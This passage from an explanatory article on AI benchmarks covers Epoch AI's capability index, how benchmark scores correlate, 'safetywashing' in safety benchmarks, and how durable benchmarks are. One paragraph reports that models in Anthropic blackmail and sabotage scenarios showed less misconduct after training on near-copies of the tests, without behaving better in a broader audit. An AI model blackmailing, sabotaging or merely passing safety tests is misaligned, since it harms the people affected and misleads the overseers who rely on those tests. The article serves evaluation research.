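A single value for general ability summarises these models fairly well. Both were far above GPT-5's 150 in general ability and in software, so either would have been a much better choice than a leading model from a year earlier, whichever field a buyer cared about. But ranking them by that value gives the wrong order in software. On a software benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.1, Fable 5.1's 3-point lead in ability would make its score about 7 percentage points higher.

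The 2-point difference in general ability is weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra was better overall, because the 90% intervals Epoch AI published for slightly older models were about 6 points wide. GPT-5.5 Pro, for instance, was estimated at 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9.

The difference between fields is less likely to be due to chance because it fits an earlier pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude had done better in software and worse in mathematics than their general ability predicted, although the mathematics gap was under 1 point for two of the newest models at the time.

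These values compare models with one another. GPT-6 Astra's 170 in mathematics and 164 in software mean that it stands out more from other models in mathematics, not that it is better at mathematics than at programming in absolute terms. The values also can't show whether AI is improving faster in one field than in the other because, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, the method scales each field to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

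### What one point is worth

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That equality comes from the curve Epoch AI chose to relate ability to scores, and other curves are possible.

Suppose three models score 50%, 73% and 88% on one benchmark. Epoch AI's curve spaces them equally. A curve that flattens more abruptly near 100% (the complementary log-log curve) makes the second step about 25% smaller than the first. Its mirror image, which flattens more gradually near 100%, makes the second step about 14% larger. All three curves rank the models in the same order. Comparing how well the curves fit many benchmarks can rule out some of them, but it can't show that equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of intelligence or usefulness.

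This matters most for claims about the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues propose watching the scale for a sudden acceleration, which could be an early sign that AI is speeding up its own development. In simulations, they could reliably detect a doubling of the rate within two to three months, but the simulated data followed their model's assumptions. With real data, an apparent acceleration could also come from a change in the benchmarks. If benchmark makers add many hard mathematics tests just as developers begin to concentrate on mathematics, that skill will count for more in the general index, and the index will rise faster. Comparing the trend with measures based on different kinds of task can help.

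The choice of benchmarks affects rankings too. An index with a larger share of software tests could have put Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

### Why scores rise together

The index works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives two possible reasons. Models may have a general ability, somewhat like what IQ tests are meant to measure in people. Or developers may work separately on every field that benchmarks cover, for example by buying training data for each. Scores would then rise together even if progress in one field didn't improve performance in the others.

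The second possibility is a serious problem for anyone who uses the index to predict performance on work that no benchmark covers. If developers train for all 40 benchmarks, averaging the 40 scores won't remove the effect. Epoch AI acknowledges that such training can make its estimates too high. It also mentions some evidence that the practice is more common among developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. If so, those models are further behind the leaders than the index suggests.

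Other evidence points to a more general ability. Models have improved at Epoch AI's set of puzzles from a game it has not named, although developers probably did not train on that game. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs, they do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. In the experiment by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, benchmarks ranked models more similarly after every model had been trained for each test. If unequal training for the tests were the main reason benchmarks agree, equal training should have reduced the agreement.

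Both explanations are probably partly right. The puzzles and programs show that skills spread beyond the exact training material, but because these tasks have clear answers, they are weaker evidence about work that is hard to grade. In a May 2026 Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, suggested keeping secret tests in unrelated areas, such as office work and video games, and checking whether scores rise together. He added that even this could mislead if a developer happened to buy training tasks that resembled one of the tests.

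### Safety scores that follow general ability

A shared factor is a particular problem for safety benchmarks, because their scores may partly reflect general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined dozens of models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark followed that score. Some followed it very closely, including TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions, and tests of ethical knowledge. Tests of social bias and of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, followed it much less. More capable models scored as more dangerous on tests of knowledge useful for making weapons.

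Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in general capability as progress in safety. Suppose a developer announces that its new model scores 10 points higher on TruthfulQA. If any model with the same increase in capability would have gained 10 points, the developer's safety research may have contributed nothing. The test still has value, because users benefit if the model repeats fewer falsehoods, but a score that rises with general capability can't show whether safety work is keeping pace. One remedy is to compare the model with others of equal capability.

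Those results are for models from 2024 and earlier, and the correlations may have changed since. A low correlation with capability also isn't enough to show that a benchmark measures safety. In later experiments by Anthropic with blackmail and sabotage scenarios, training on near-copies of the test lowered the misconduct rate without improving the model's behaviour in a broader audit. A developer therefore has to rule out both greater capability and training on similar scenarios as the cause of a better safety score before claiming that the model is safer.

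### What benchmark papers leave unsupported

These difficulties begin when benchmark makers decide what a benchmark should measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each paper defined the ability being tested, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its conclusions.

Many papers named an ability such as reasoning or harmlessness without defining it clearly, or used a disputed definition. Without a clear definition, nobody can check whether the questions cover the ability. Only 16% of the papers used statistical methods to compare models, so readers of the others could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

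About 27% of the benchmarks used convenience sampling, meaning they took questions that were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score would not show that a model can handle awkward ones. In the theory section's notation, this is a difference between P and Q.

The review covers what the papers reported, and a benchmark can be good even if its paper explains it badly, or have bad questions even if its paper defines the ability carefully. Bean and colleagues recommend that makers first define the ability they want to measure, then choose tasks that represent it and give evidence that the score supports their claims.

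### Whether benchmarks can last

The case for pessimism is that models now solve many new benchmarks within months, while some benchmarks cost millions of dollars to make. In the podcast, Burnham and his colleague Tom Adamczewski argued that this cost is acceptable. Adamczewski expected the benefits to rise with the costs, because knowing what AI can do becomes more valuable as AI becomes more powerful.

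Burnham's main example of a durable benchmark was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023. Experts wrote the questions and tried to answer one another's, which showed that a physicist could not easily solve the chemistry problems. This process was expensive, but he estimated that the benchmark stayed useful for about two years, even though a new generation of reasoning models arrived in that time. He also argued that a benchmark can be valuable even if models solve it the day it is released, because the result replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite fact.

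Adamczewski's experience with MirrorCode shows how difficult it is to keep a benchmark too hard for models to solve. A model receives a program's documentation and can run the program, but it can't see the code, and it has to write a new version that behaves identically. The makers can raise the difficulty by choosing larger programs, since programs range from a few lines of code to millions. Adamczewski had expected a very hard test, but models solved many of the early tasks before its release. One was to rewrite a formatted-text converter of about 16,000 lines, which he guessed would take an unaided engineer several weeks. In May, the best models still could not finish the largest programs, even after producing up to a billion tokens.

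Both men recommended trying a few sample tasks on current models before spending months on the rest. AI also helps to build benchmarks. Adamczewski guessed that it doubled his speed, but acknowledged that people are bad at judging such gains. Choosing good tasks still took human judgement, because the models' suggestions were often poor.

Adamczewski and Burnham disagreed about how much benchmark scores reveal. Adamczewski said that in 2020 he would have expected an AI that could answer half of GPQA's questions to have a far larger effect on the economy than it did. He suspects that something about long, complicated work is inherently hard to capture in a test. Burnham replied that a good GPQA score shows only that a model can answer self-contained science questions, and that people should not have expected more. The two positions are compatible on this point, since Burnham's narrower reading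 of the score avoids the mistaken expectation but doesn't help predict a model's economic effect.

In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Burnham suggests making harder tests by giving up at least one of four features of the classic benchmark: it used only text, took a human expert a few hours at most, was easy to mark and contained tasks that experts could do better than AI.

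| Change | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add images | Match the parts of a piece of furniture to the steps in its manual | Low; one person can make a small test in a week |
| Use longer tasks | Play a series of strategy games, or rebuild a large program | Long, expensive runs and more preparation |
| Accept answers that are hard to mark | Enter a short-story contest or submit a paper to a journal | Experts' time, and a long wait for results |
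| Go beyond human experts | Solve an open mathematics problem or speed up widely used software | Finding suitable problems, and often no simple percentage score |

The first option is the cheapest, but it may not last long because it is the closest to the old kind of benchmark. In May, the best models identified the right step for about 40% of the furniture parts. Longer tasks can test whether a model learns from experience, which short questions can't. In August, Epoch AI reported that models that played a long board game repeatedly improved little, if at all, between games.

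Burnham recommends using existing judges for answers that are hard to mark. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI systems' proofs by the same criteria they used for students' proofs. Few fields have such a careful system, and reviewers in some fields are already overworked. Human marking also makes it impractical to test every new model as soon as it appears.

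Tasks beyond human ability have no human score at which they stop being useful. If the goal is to make a program faster, a model can keep improving on the best version so far. An open mathematics problem can be solved only once, but the solution is valuable in itself, even if it is weak evidence of how the model would do on the next problem.
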